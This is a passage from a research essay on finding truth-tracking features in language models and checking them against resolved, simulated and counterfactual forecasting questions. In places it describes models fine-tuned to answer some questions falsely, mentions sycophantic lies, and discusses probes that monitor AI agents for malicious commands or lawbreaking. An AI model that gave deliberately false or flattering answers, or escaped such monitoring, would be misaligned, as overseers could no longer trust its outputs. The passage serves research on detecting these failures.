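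The experiment gave less support for running the label-free search over the unresolvable questions as well. When Contrast-Consistent Search covered all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones, recovery fell from 54% to 15%, even though the researchers specified which end of the direction meant "true". Recovery with a related method, which takes the direction along which the pairs differ most, fell from 54% to 36%. Bob's prompts may have added a second consistent feature that the search could find. Recovery also depended on the prompt format. In Mistral 7B, the related method's recovery rose from 35% to 67% when every prompt ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?"

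Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of Bob. It records the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags any question that produces an unusual pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A similar alarm could warn a researcher that a model is handling a counterfactual in an unfamiliar way. However, somebody would have to choose the threshold for flagging a pattern, and a threshold based on easy questions might also reject truthful answers to hard ones.

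These results date from December 2023, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. Recovery rose with the capability of the base model, which is encouraging because current models are far more capable. But the task was easier than judging questions that never resolve. Bob's hard questions differ from Alice's easy ones only in degree, with larger numbers and smaller towns, and the models knew many of the answers. Bob's errors also came late in training, mostly through fine-tuning that changes few weights, so an earlier representation of truth could survive. Recovery fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers retrained all the weights. Unlike Bob's errors, conventional opinion is learned alongside the facts throughout training, so it may be harder to separate from them.

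### Weighting candidates by an easy test

One of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested is very similar to choosing a feature by outcomes. They gave each method a base model, labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard examples. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger, while the hard sets included solutions to school mathematics problems, political statements and sequences of computer commands. The methods could not use information about which distracting features a hard set contained, how many of its items were true, or whether all of them had answers. A researcher with a list of unresolvable questions would also lack this information.

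The method works as follows:

1. Run each hard example through the model twice, once with a positive answer such as "yes" added and once with a negative one, and take the difference between the two activation vectors.
2. Find the directions along which these differences vary most, and treat the first 128 or 256 as candidates.
3. Measure each candidate's AUROC on the number comparisons.
4. Give each candidate a weight proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1), and score the hard examples by the weighted sum of the candidates' outputs.

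A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6, but the weighting doesn't select a single candidate. If one candidate out of 256 ranked the comparisons perfectly and the other 255 did no better than chance, the perfect one would have only 37% of the total weight. Replacing 0.1 with a much smaller number would put nearly all the weight on the best candidate. Either way, the labels are used only to compare directions that the search found without them, not to fit a new one.

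Canavan and colleagues hoped that the search would find the concepts that matter in the hard set, and that the easy labels would then exclude the spurious ones. They tested this and other methods by adding distractions. In one experiment, each prompt contained a mathematics problem with two solutions and reported that a professor agreed with one of the answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Odd punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Number comparisons can't expose a candidate feature that mixes truth with deference to professors, because no professor appears in them, and the feature would rank them as accurately as one that tracks only truth.

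Results on existing datasets were mixed. On the fact-checked political statements, most methods followed political leaning, and only the weighted sums of high-variance directions followed accuracy more closely than leaning. The easy labels don't fully explain this success, because one version of the weighting used no labels and relied on agreement among the candidates. On comments from news sites, the weighted sums failed along with nearly everything else. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their answers matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better.

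The easy labels did best at detecting malicious commands. Each example contained a task and ten commands that an AI agent had run, and in the malicious sequences the agent downloaded and executed a dummy malware file. Nearly all behaviour would be safe in real monitoring, so the researchers also tried unlabelled sets in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. An ordinary probe trained only on number comparisons had an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on a trivial subject can therefore transfer to a distant one, but a researcher without labels for the commands could not have known which model it would work in.

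### Claims with no right answer

For their hardest test, Canavan and colleagues used the mixture of mathematics solutions and normative political claims, on which a method should be confident only about the mathematics. One claim was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They measured success by relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions:

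relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the sets of scores on the mathematics solutions and the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose a method gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one, with equal numbers of each. If it gives 0.5 to every political claim, its relative confidence is 100%. If it instead gives 1 to liberal claims and 0 to conservative ones, also in equal numbers, its relative confidence is 50%. A method that gave 1 to every mathematics solution and 0 to every political claim would get 0%.

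Every method stayed below 60% except the ceilings, which had labels for the mixed set. When the two averages are equal, a value of 60% means the political scores are about 82% as widely spread as the mathematical ones. Some of the methods below 60% had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics but still gave confident verdicts on questions without answers.

The methods failed in different ways. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, reports that one prompting method classified all the liberal answers as correct. Contrast-Consistent Search separated the mathematics from the politics. The method that weights high-variance directions by the easy test did not rank the mathematics solutions well enough.

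The confidence penalty helps explain the result for Contrast-Consistent Search, because it pushes the probe to classify every claim confidently as true or false, including claims that have no answer. A probe that detects only whether an example is about politics can satisfy both of the method's penalties.

Choosing a feature by outcomes would reject a candidate that only separated mathematics from politics, because it couldn't rank correct solutions above wrong ones. But a candidate that scored mathematics correctly and also scored liberal claims as true would pass. A researcher would need labels marking the political claims as having no answer to detect the problem.

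The ceiling methods had such labels. One was a probe trained to give 0.5 to normative claims, and it did well. A researcher who can recognise normative claims could train a similar probe, but it might learn to give 0.5 to anything that looks political, which would be a mistake for the question about Reagan and the Soviet Union if that question has an answer.

Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic, since mathematics and political argument look so different that some methods sorted the examples by source. They did not test methods that retrain the model, stricter consistency requirements, or models that deliberately interfere with the search. In some respects their tests favoured the methods. They used labels to pick the layer where Contrast-Consistent Search did best on the mathematics and, for purely label-free probes, to pick whichever end of the direction gave the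 higher AUROC.

They also warn that failures may go unnoticed. For example, someone might use a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. The method could score well on standard benchmarks, but because nobody has labels for the real cases, its errors might stay hidden until they caused a catastrophe.

### Withholding a verdict

A truth feature could do less harm on answerless questions if researchers had a second probe to detect those questions and ignored the feature on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether models contain a signal that such a probe could use. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither", reasoning that a model could not have learned anything for or against them. They combined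 these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and ran the tests on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented statements as true or false with confidence, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure that withheld a label unless exactly one of the two fitted. A probe trained with all three labels did better, including on subjects outside its training data. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a single score from false to true leaves out part of what the model represents. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may fail to detect what the model represents.

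Questions about invented names are convenient tests, but they are an unusual kind of answerless question. A probe might detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar word, whereas a claim about wealth taxes contains only familiar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest checking the result on more natural examples, such as events after a model's training data ends.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used questions closer to those that never resolve. They distinguished questions that leave out necessary information, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. Some of the last kind concerned the future, unsolved problems, controversies or counterfactuals. They trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in six models.

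The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.97 for transfer between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 for transfer between two sets of questions about passages. But probes trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, although they were almost perfect on their own set.

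This may be evidence that models represent the two kinds of unanswerability separately, but it may also reflect a flaw in the datasets. The answerable questions came from collections of factual trivia, and people had written the unanswerable ones separately, so the wording often revealed whether a question was answerable. A classifier based only on which words a question contained had an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to the mathematics set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the models represent the two kinds separately.

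Simpler detectors may transfer better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compares a trained classifier with a method based on a single direction, and reports that performance on unseen datasets dropped by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the single direction. Resolved questions alone can't train a detector of this kind, because all of them turned out to have answers. The researcher would also need examples of answerless questions, and the results of Kamiński and colleagues suggest including several kinds.

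### Probes on news forecasts

None of these experiments used outcomes that came after a forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on news questions that had resolved. One question, resolved in June 2025, was where the first court hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence would take place. Most prompts included up to five news articles. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, wrote out its reasoning, gave a short answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Another language model then compared the answer with what had happened.

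Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model's answer would prove correct. They used one answer to each of about 52,000 questions, holding back a tenth of the questions for checking. The model had already been trained on the same collection. After trying every layer and several ways of combining activations across the text, they chose a probe at layer 21 and tested it on ten answers to each of 302 other questions.

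The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but it was better calibrated. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. This calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model gave an answer a 93% chance of being correct, it was right only 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

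Calibration weakened on questions from other news sources:

| Questions | Probe's calibration error | Stated confidence's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe stayed ahead on the Al Jazeera questions, but it removed only about a fifth of the error, compared with about half on the main test set. These questions differed from the main set in theme and sometimes in prompt format, but they were still ordinary news questions with known answers.

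Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models that they had not trained. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.102 and 0.255. The probes also had higher AUROCs than stated confidence in both models, although in GLM-4.7-Flash the advantage was no longer statistically clear once the researchers excluded cases where the reasoning revealed the answer. So even models without special training on these forecasts contain useful information about whether their answers are correct.

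Whether an answer will prove correct is a different property from whether a statement is true, though for a yes-or-no question one can be converted into the other. If the model answers "no" to "Will the central bank cut rates?" and the probe gives that answer an 80% chance of being correct, the implied chance of a cut is 20%. The question about the rapper's hearing isn't yes-or-no, so a low score shows only that the model has probably named the wrong court. Even for yes-or-no questions, the converted probability depends on which answer the model gave, whereas the candidates in a label-free search assign a probability to the statement itself.

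A probe can also predict correctness from signs that have little to do with the claim. The model was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt contained the right answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by recognising prompts that contain the answer, but relatively few did, so this probably explains only part of the probe's accuracy. Counterfactual questions would lack this sign, because no article reports what would have happened without Reagan.

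Two further experiments suggest that the probe follows the model's assessment of the evidence. The researchers removed real articles from some prompts and added a fabricated article to others. Across both experiments, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. The model accepted the fabricated article on more than four-fifths of the questions, and usually cited it. A false report should not raise the score of a feature that tracks truth, but the 84% figure combines the two experiments, so it doesn't show how often the fabricated article raised the probe's score. The overall result fits Lu's finding that probes trained on correctness tend to follow the model's judgement when the two conflict.

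Correctness probes also sometimes transfer poorly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on trivia worked on various other knowledge questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues had more success within mathematics. Their probe for the base version of Qwen3-8B, trained on one collection of problems, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on competition problems, compared with 0.75 for the best method without a probe.

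Every question in the forecasting tests had resolved, because the researchers needed an outcome to decide whether an answer was correct. On a question about a wealth tax, the same probe would still produce a number between 0 and 1, but "correct" would have no agreed meaning. "Correct" might have a meaning for counterfactuals, but no one could measure the probe's calibration error on them. That error roughly tripled when the tests moved to Al Jazeera, even though those questions could still be checked. Counterfactuals would differ from the original questions in much more than their publisher.

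## Simulated worlds in which distant and counterfactual questions can be scored

Researchers can use a simulated world, such as a computer game, to label questions about the distant future and about what would have happened otherwise, because they can rerun the game from a saved state. They can't rerun real history to find out, for example, how the Cold War would have gone without Reagan.

The researcher runs the simulation to some point, saves its complete state, and gives forecasters a description of the world at that moment. Running the simulation forward from there settles the long-range questions without waiting decades. To settle a counterfactual question, the researcher reloads the saved state, changes one thing, such as a country's form of government, and runs the simulation forward again. The researcher can then check whether the forecasters who do best on ordinary near-term questions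 also do best on distant and counterfactual ones.

### People forecasting altered games

From 2018 to 2021, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme that tested people in this way. It cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Karger and colleagues. The agency wanted to draw better lessons from past mistakes. A review that blames an intelligence failure on unchecked assumptions implies that checking them would have prevented the failure, which is a counterfactual claim. The programme's page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that hardly any research had measured how often such claims are accurate.

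Tetlock took part in the FOCUS programme and described it in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz. It used the strategy game Civilization V because the game is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a part. These features also make real history hard to learn from, but in the game people can check counterfactual judgements. Teams had to work out, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Tetlock warned that knowledge of the real world could mislead them, since the game has its own logic.

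Tetlock also called it a "leap of faith" to expect people who reason well about simulated worlds to reason better about the real one. Karger and colleagues have proposed similar exercises for people who forecast catastrophic risks, using models of climate, pandemics and nuclear deterrence. They are cautious too, because a century of research has shown that training in one subject is hard to carry over to another, even when the two differ only superficially.

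Published accuracy results from FOCUS are scarce. IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations and that the programme helped analysts answer what-if questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures. The most specific numbers come from *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues. Participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a traffic simulator, and worked in teams of three. Each team spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Participants studied what had happened in the original game, drew up a causal model of the outcome, made a forecast, and revised it after discussion.

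The poster compares ways of combining the three members' forecasts, but reports only how much each changed the error relative to a plain average. Including each member's earlier forecast as well as the final one reduced the error most, by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members with higher "factual outcome accuracy" increased it by 0.0019. If this measure records how well members judged the game as it was actually played, the result is relevant to choosing a truth feature, because accuracy about what happened did not help identify who was right about what would have happened. But Widmer and colleagues don't define the measure on the poster, and it may record only whether members reported the original game correctly. The 0.0019 increase is also small enough to be due to chance.

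Other researchers have used simulations to test research methods instead of people. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that tested social scientists' methods on simulated societies whose true workings the organisers knew.

### Thirty models and seven horizons

Language models can answer far more questions than a team of three people, which makes it easier to compare forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models' forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. In the game, several computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology, collect gold and fight one another. The test is a companion to ForecastBench, which scores models on real events.

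The models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60. One report has about 300 lines of text and six maps, and shows that the Komi hold 19 cities while the Tongans and the Swiss have lost all their territory. The models then give a probability that, for example, the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions cover 11 worlds and seven horizons, spaced 30 turns apart from turn 90 to turn 270.

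To check that the models could read the reports, Lee and colleagues also asked 562 questions about turn 60 itself. The nine models they focused on all had Brier scores below 0.032 on these questions, so misreading the reports can't explain much of their error on the forecasts. Their average Brier score on the forecasts was 0.205 at the first horizon, 0.287 at the fifth and 0.264 at the seventh. Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the fifth and seventh horizons.

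For 30 models, Lee and colleagues also had scores on real-world ForecastBench questions, limited to those that resolve automatically against published data. They ranked the models by these scores and compared the ranking with the one at each simulated horizon. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They made the same comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability:

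| Horizon | Turn | Correlation with real-world forecasting | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 180 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 210 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 240 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 270 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The third column is the closest available measure of how well a choice based on resolved questions holds up on distant ones. Suppose a researcher picks two models at random and keeps the one with the better real-world record. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that model is also the better forecaster about 72% of the time at the first simulated horizon, 56% at the fifth, which is close to chance, and 66% at the seventh.

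Moving from real events to a game accounts for some of the loss even at the first horizon. The game and the reports stay the same between the first and fifth horizons, so the further decline comes from distance in time or from chance. With only 30 models, the 95% intervals are wide, at about −0.2 to 0.5 for the fifth horizon and 0.1 to 0.7 for the seventh. The apparent recovery after the fifth horizon may therefore be noise. It may also reflect difficulty, because the nine models' forecasts were worst at the fifth horizon, and a ranking is less informative when nearly all the forecasts are guesses.

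At every horizon, general capability predicted the simulated scores at least as well as real-world forecasting did (last column). This suggests that real-world forecasting predicts simulated scores mainly because more capable models do better at most tasks. Candidate truth features found inside one model all share that model's general capability, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a feature's accuracy on real-world questions to predict its accuracy on simulated ones.

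### A new government and 500 gold

The counterfactual part of ForecastBench-Sim is smaller. Lee and colleagues copied the saved game at turn 60, either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and ran the altered version forward.

Editing the saved game separates the effect of a change from the circumstances that usually accompany it. Civilizations that become republics on their own may already be richer or better at science, so their later success would not show the effect of becoming a republic. The earlier mask mandate example had the same problem. In the edited game, the researchers choose which civilization becomes a republic, so its wealth can't be the reason for the change.

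The models answered each question twice, once without being told of the change and once after being told. Lee and colleagues scored both answers against the altered game and called the improvement from the first to the second the intervention gain. The information improved all nine models' forecasts on average under both changes. The gains in Brier score ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

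A model might also change its forecast just because a question contains the word "if". To test this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a conditional question in which the condition changed nothing. The model's Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question, so the conditional wording alone had little effect. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360.

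Lee and colleagues use the score of 0.360 to show that the model responded to the content of the change, but the score is very poor, worse than answering 0.5 every time. It can still be consistent with the other models' positive gains if the change of government altered the outcomes a great deal. If this model gained about as much as the others from hearing of the change, forecasts that ignored it would have scored between about 0.39 and 0.42. On this reading, hearing of the change helps, but the model remains far less accurate about the altered world than about the original. Accuracy about what will happen would then be weak evidence of accuracy about what would happen under a different government, though one pilot with one model can't establish this.

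A more direct test would compare the models' rankings on the unaltered and altered games, as Lee and colleagues did for the different horizons. They don't report that comparison, and they describe the interventions as demonstrations rather than a fully powered benchmark.

Chance also adds noise to these scores. Two runs from the same saved game can differ even if nobody edits it, so one altered run is a single draw from many possible futures. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times and scoring forecasts against the frequency of the event. Suppose a war breaks out in 70% of the altered runs and a forecaster gave it 60%. The forecaster's expected Brier score against a single run is 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from chance and 0.01 from the forecaster's error. The score against the frequency is 0.01. Removing most of the noise in this way would make it much easier to tell two candidate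 features apart.

These questions also differ from the one about Reagan in what the forecaster knows. A historian asking whether the Soviet Union would have collapsed anyway knows that it did collapse, whereas the models have no information from after turn 60 of either game. Their task is closer to predicting the effect of a policy. The participants studied by Widmer and colleagues could look up how the original game had gone, so their position was more like the historian's.

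### Better models with worse forecasts

The ranking weakens with distance and partly recovers on the yes-or-no questions, but it reverses on numerical questions from the same kind of simulation. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury, giving five percentiles for each. For example, a 90th percentile of 1,500 gold means the model assigns a 10% chance to more than 1,500.

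They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better. If F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least the outcome y and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the amount be z or less?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold z.

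At the first horizon, turn 90, more capable models made better numerical forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy across 28 models. At the seventh horizon, turn 270, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so picking the most capable model would have tended to give bad forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues compared accuracy with general capability, not with accuracy at another horizon. Still, the two correlations limit how well early success can predict later success. If capability correlates at +0.67 with one ranking of a set of models and at −0.42 with another, the correlation between the two rankings can't exceed about 0.39 and could be strongly negative.

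The reversal depended on what the models were forecasting. It appeared for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can fall sharply; treasuries, for example, fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the worlds. The reversal did not appear for the number of technologies, which can't decrease in the game, or for a civilization's overall score. Only the result for treasury was statistically significant by itself, but the six quantities divided as the explanation predicts.

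According to that explanation, more capable models are better at noticing when growth is accelerating, and they continue the trend further. Their 90th percentile rises steeply while their 10th percentile stays roughly where it was. This makes the 90th percentile more accurate over short periods, when the growth usually continues. Over long periods, a war or an epidemic control measure often ends the growth, and the outcome is far below the 90th percentile. Consistent with this, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the first horizon to −0.57 at the seventh, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed.

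Merrill and colleagues tested the explanation outside the game with 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed transmission. The models saw the first 60 days of growth as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse (correlation −0.62). They did better (+0.61) when the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, so the drop alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

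The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis, and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the growth was known to have ended, so the cases can't show how often a forecaster would meet the problem. The measles data are better evidence of that because they cover 1,339 seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, with no selection for severity. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, about zero at eight weeks, and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

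Assistant training may add to the effect. Merrill and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of two sizes of Llama 3.1 on new artificial epidemics. The assistant version's error was at least ten times the base version's on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. A check on the base version would not have been a safe guide to the assistant version, as with the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied.

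These results show a second way a feature can do well on resolved questions and badly elsewhere. S fails because it follows conventional opinion where nobody can check. A feature that extrapolated every growth trend would fail even on matters where no conventional opinion exists. Over a few weeks it would score better than a rival that expected growth to end, but over a few months it would score worse.

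The models often had the knowledge they needed. When asked directly about the hyperinflation data, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Telling them what the numbers measured removed the reversal for COVID-19 but did not weaken it for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. A probe might read the neglected possibility from the activations, which is the kind of information that label-free methods were meant to recover, but it might equally read the trend that the model followed. Merrill and colleagues leave the models' internal representations to a separate paper.

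### Why yes-or-no scores don't reverse

On the yes-or-no questions from the same simulation, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The form of the question doesn't explain this. Merrill and colleagues converted each numerical forecast for the quantities that can fall sharply into the probability that the outcome would exceed the median of the actual outcomes. Scored this way, the forecasts had a correlation with capability of +0.50, compared with −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS.

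The difference comes from how the two scores treat large errors. Suppose a civilization has only 100 gold at turn 270. Two models each gave a 60% chance that it would have more than 500, so both get a Brier score of 0.36. But one put its 90th percentile at 1,500 gold and the other at 10,000. When the outcome is below a forecast 90th percentile, the usual penalty for that percentile is a tenth of the gap between them, which is 140 for the first model and 990 for the second. The Brier score at 500 gold can never exceed 1, however absurd the forecast.

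The bolder model may even do better on yes-or-no questions. It gives a higher probability to large amounts, which improves its score in worlds where growth continues. In worlds where growth ends, it loses only a little more than its rival on any one threshold. At the seventh horizon, an average of 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90% because their upper estimates were higher, but they had worse numerical scores because those estimates were so far off in worlds where growth had ended.

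The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores across thresholds, and less capable models can score better on it even when they score worse at every threshold tested. On the measles data, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds spread across the range of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. But the CRPS also includes thresholds far above almost anything that happened. If a model's 90th percentile is a million cases and the real numbers are in the hundreds, most of its penalty comes from thresholds that nobody would think to ask about.

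This is partly reassuring for a truth feature, which gives probabilities to statements and so can't be wrong by a factor of seven million on any of them. But large numerical errors are still possible when someone uses the feature to estimate a quantity. To estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, a researcher might use the feature to get the probability of more than ten million deaths, then a hundred million, then a billion. Together, these probabilities amount to a numerical forecast, and a feature chosen on ordinary thresholds could be badly wrong about the highest ones. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring models across extreme thresholds as well as the obvious one. A researcher could do the same when choosing among candidate features, since "Will measles cases exceed 200,000 this year?" resolves just as surely as the question about 2,000.

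### From whole models to features inside one

Both papers rank whole models, which differ in size, training data and developer. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ones released in late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Neither paper compares features inside a single network, although the simulator would allow it. A researcher could take an open-weight model, run a label-free search over statements about the game, and choose a candidate feature by its Brier score at turn 90. Scoring the same candidates at turn 270 and in the altered games would show whether the choice was a good one. Unlike most transfer experiments on activations, this would keep the subject and prompt format fixed and change only the horizon or add a counterfactual condition.

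The small number of worlds would be a weakness. The 4,655 questions cover only 11 worlds, or more than 400 per world, and a single war can settle many of them at once. The worlds are also alike, because they share one fixed set of rules and their computer players follow fixed programs. Lee and colleagues therefore caution that skill at the game may not transfer to worlds with opponents who adapt as people do. Many of the game's regularities that a candidate had captured at turn 90 could still apply at turn 270, whereas the forces that govern a society may change over a century.

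The game also lacks the body of conventional opinion that makes S plausible. People have written a great deal about Reagan and the Soviet Union, but nobody has written about the future of the Komi treasury, so a feature has little opinion to follow. Researchers could add a panel of commentators to each report, write their remarks so that they are usually right about turn 90 and often wrong about the altered games, and see whether the chosen candidate follows the commentators or the game. Canavan and colleagues' invented professor worked in a similar way, but the professor's opinions were random, whereas the commentators' remarks would be reliable only on questions whose outcomes arrive early.

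Even if the candidate feature tracked what happened in the game, that would be evidence only about opinions a model has just read in a prompt, not about those it absorbed during training. The method also works only for questions that running a simulated world forward can answer. A simulator could show how a wealth tax affects a treasury by turn 270, but not whether the tax is just.

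## What forecasting tournaments show about people

People faced this problem with human forecasters long before they looked for truth features in models. Someone who wants to know how likely a nuclear war is this century can't wait for the answer, but can find out who has forecast elections and commodity prices well and give those people's views more weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends doing this for advanced AI, by holding tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the best performers' longer-range forecasts. It treats the step from short horizons to long ones as an open problem.

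Old forecasts offer little help with that step. In a review of past exercises, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score. Others can be hard to check because nobody still collects reliable figures on what they predicted. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites an assessment by Fye and coworkers in which about 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. Forecasts therefore get worse with distance, but we can't tell from these figures whether the people who did best at short range were still the best at long range, which we would need to know to choose among them.

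### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The largest attempt to find out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held it between June and October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI or other threats to humanity. The rest were superforecasters, who had given unusually accurate answers to short-run geopolitical questions in Tetlock's earlier tournaments.

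Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Every participant estimated the chance of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) adds that bonuses also depended on how well people predicted one another's forecasts.

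The two groups ended far apart on most risks. These are their estimates for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
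| Extinction from a non-human cause, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

The groups agreed in the last row, where geological and astronomical records provide a base rate. This suggests that the experts weren't simply prone to giving high numbers.

Months of discussion did little to bring the AI experts and superforecasters together. Before it began, the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end the figures were 3% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Even this change may not be due to persuasion. Karger noted that AI safety was in the news at the time, which may have reassured the experts. A commenter on the institute's announcement also cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A group's median can move when members leave, even if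 nobody changes their mind.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon show they were wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

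A forecaster like that resembles S, the feature that tracks truth on questions that resolve and something else on questions that don't. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades has no reason to disagree with anyone about the next two years.

The institute then had 22 people discuss the risk more intensively, partly by debating arguments and partly by looking for evidence that might settle the dispute. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They also forecast questions that would resolve by 2030 and said how each possible answer would change their estimate of the risk. Based on these forecasts, the answer to the most informative question would, on average, narrow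 the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

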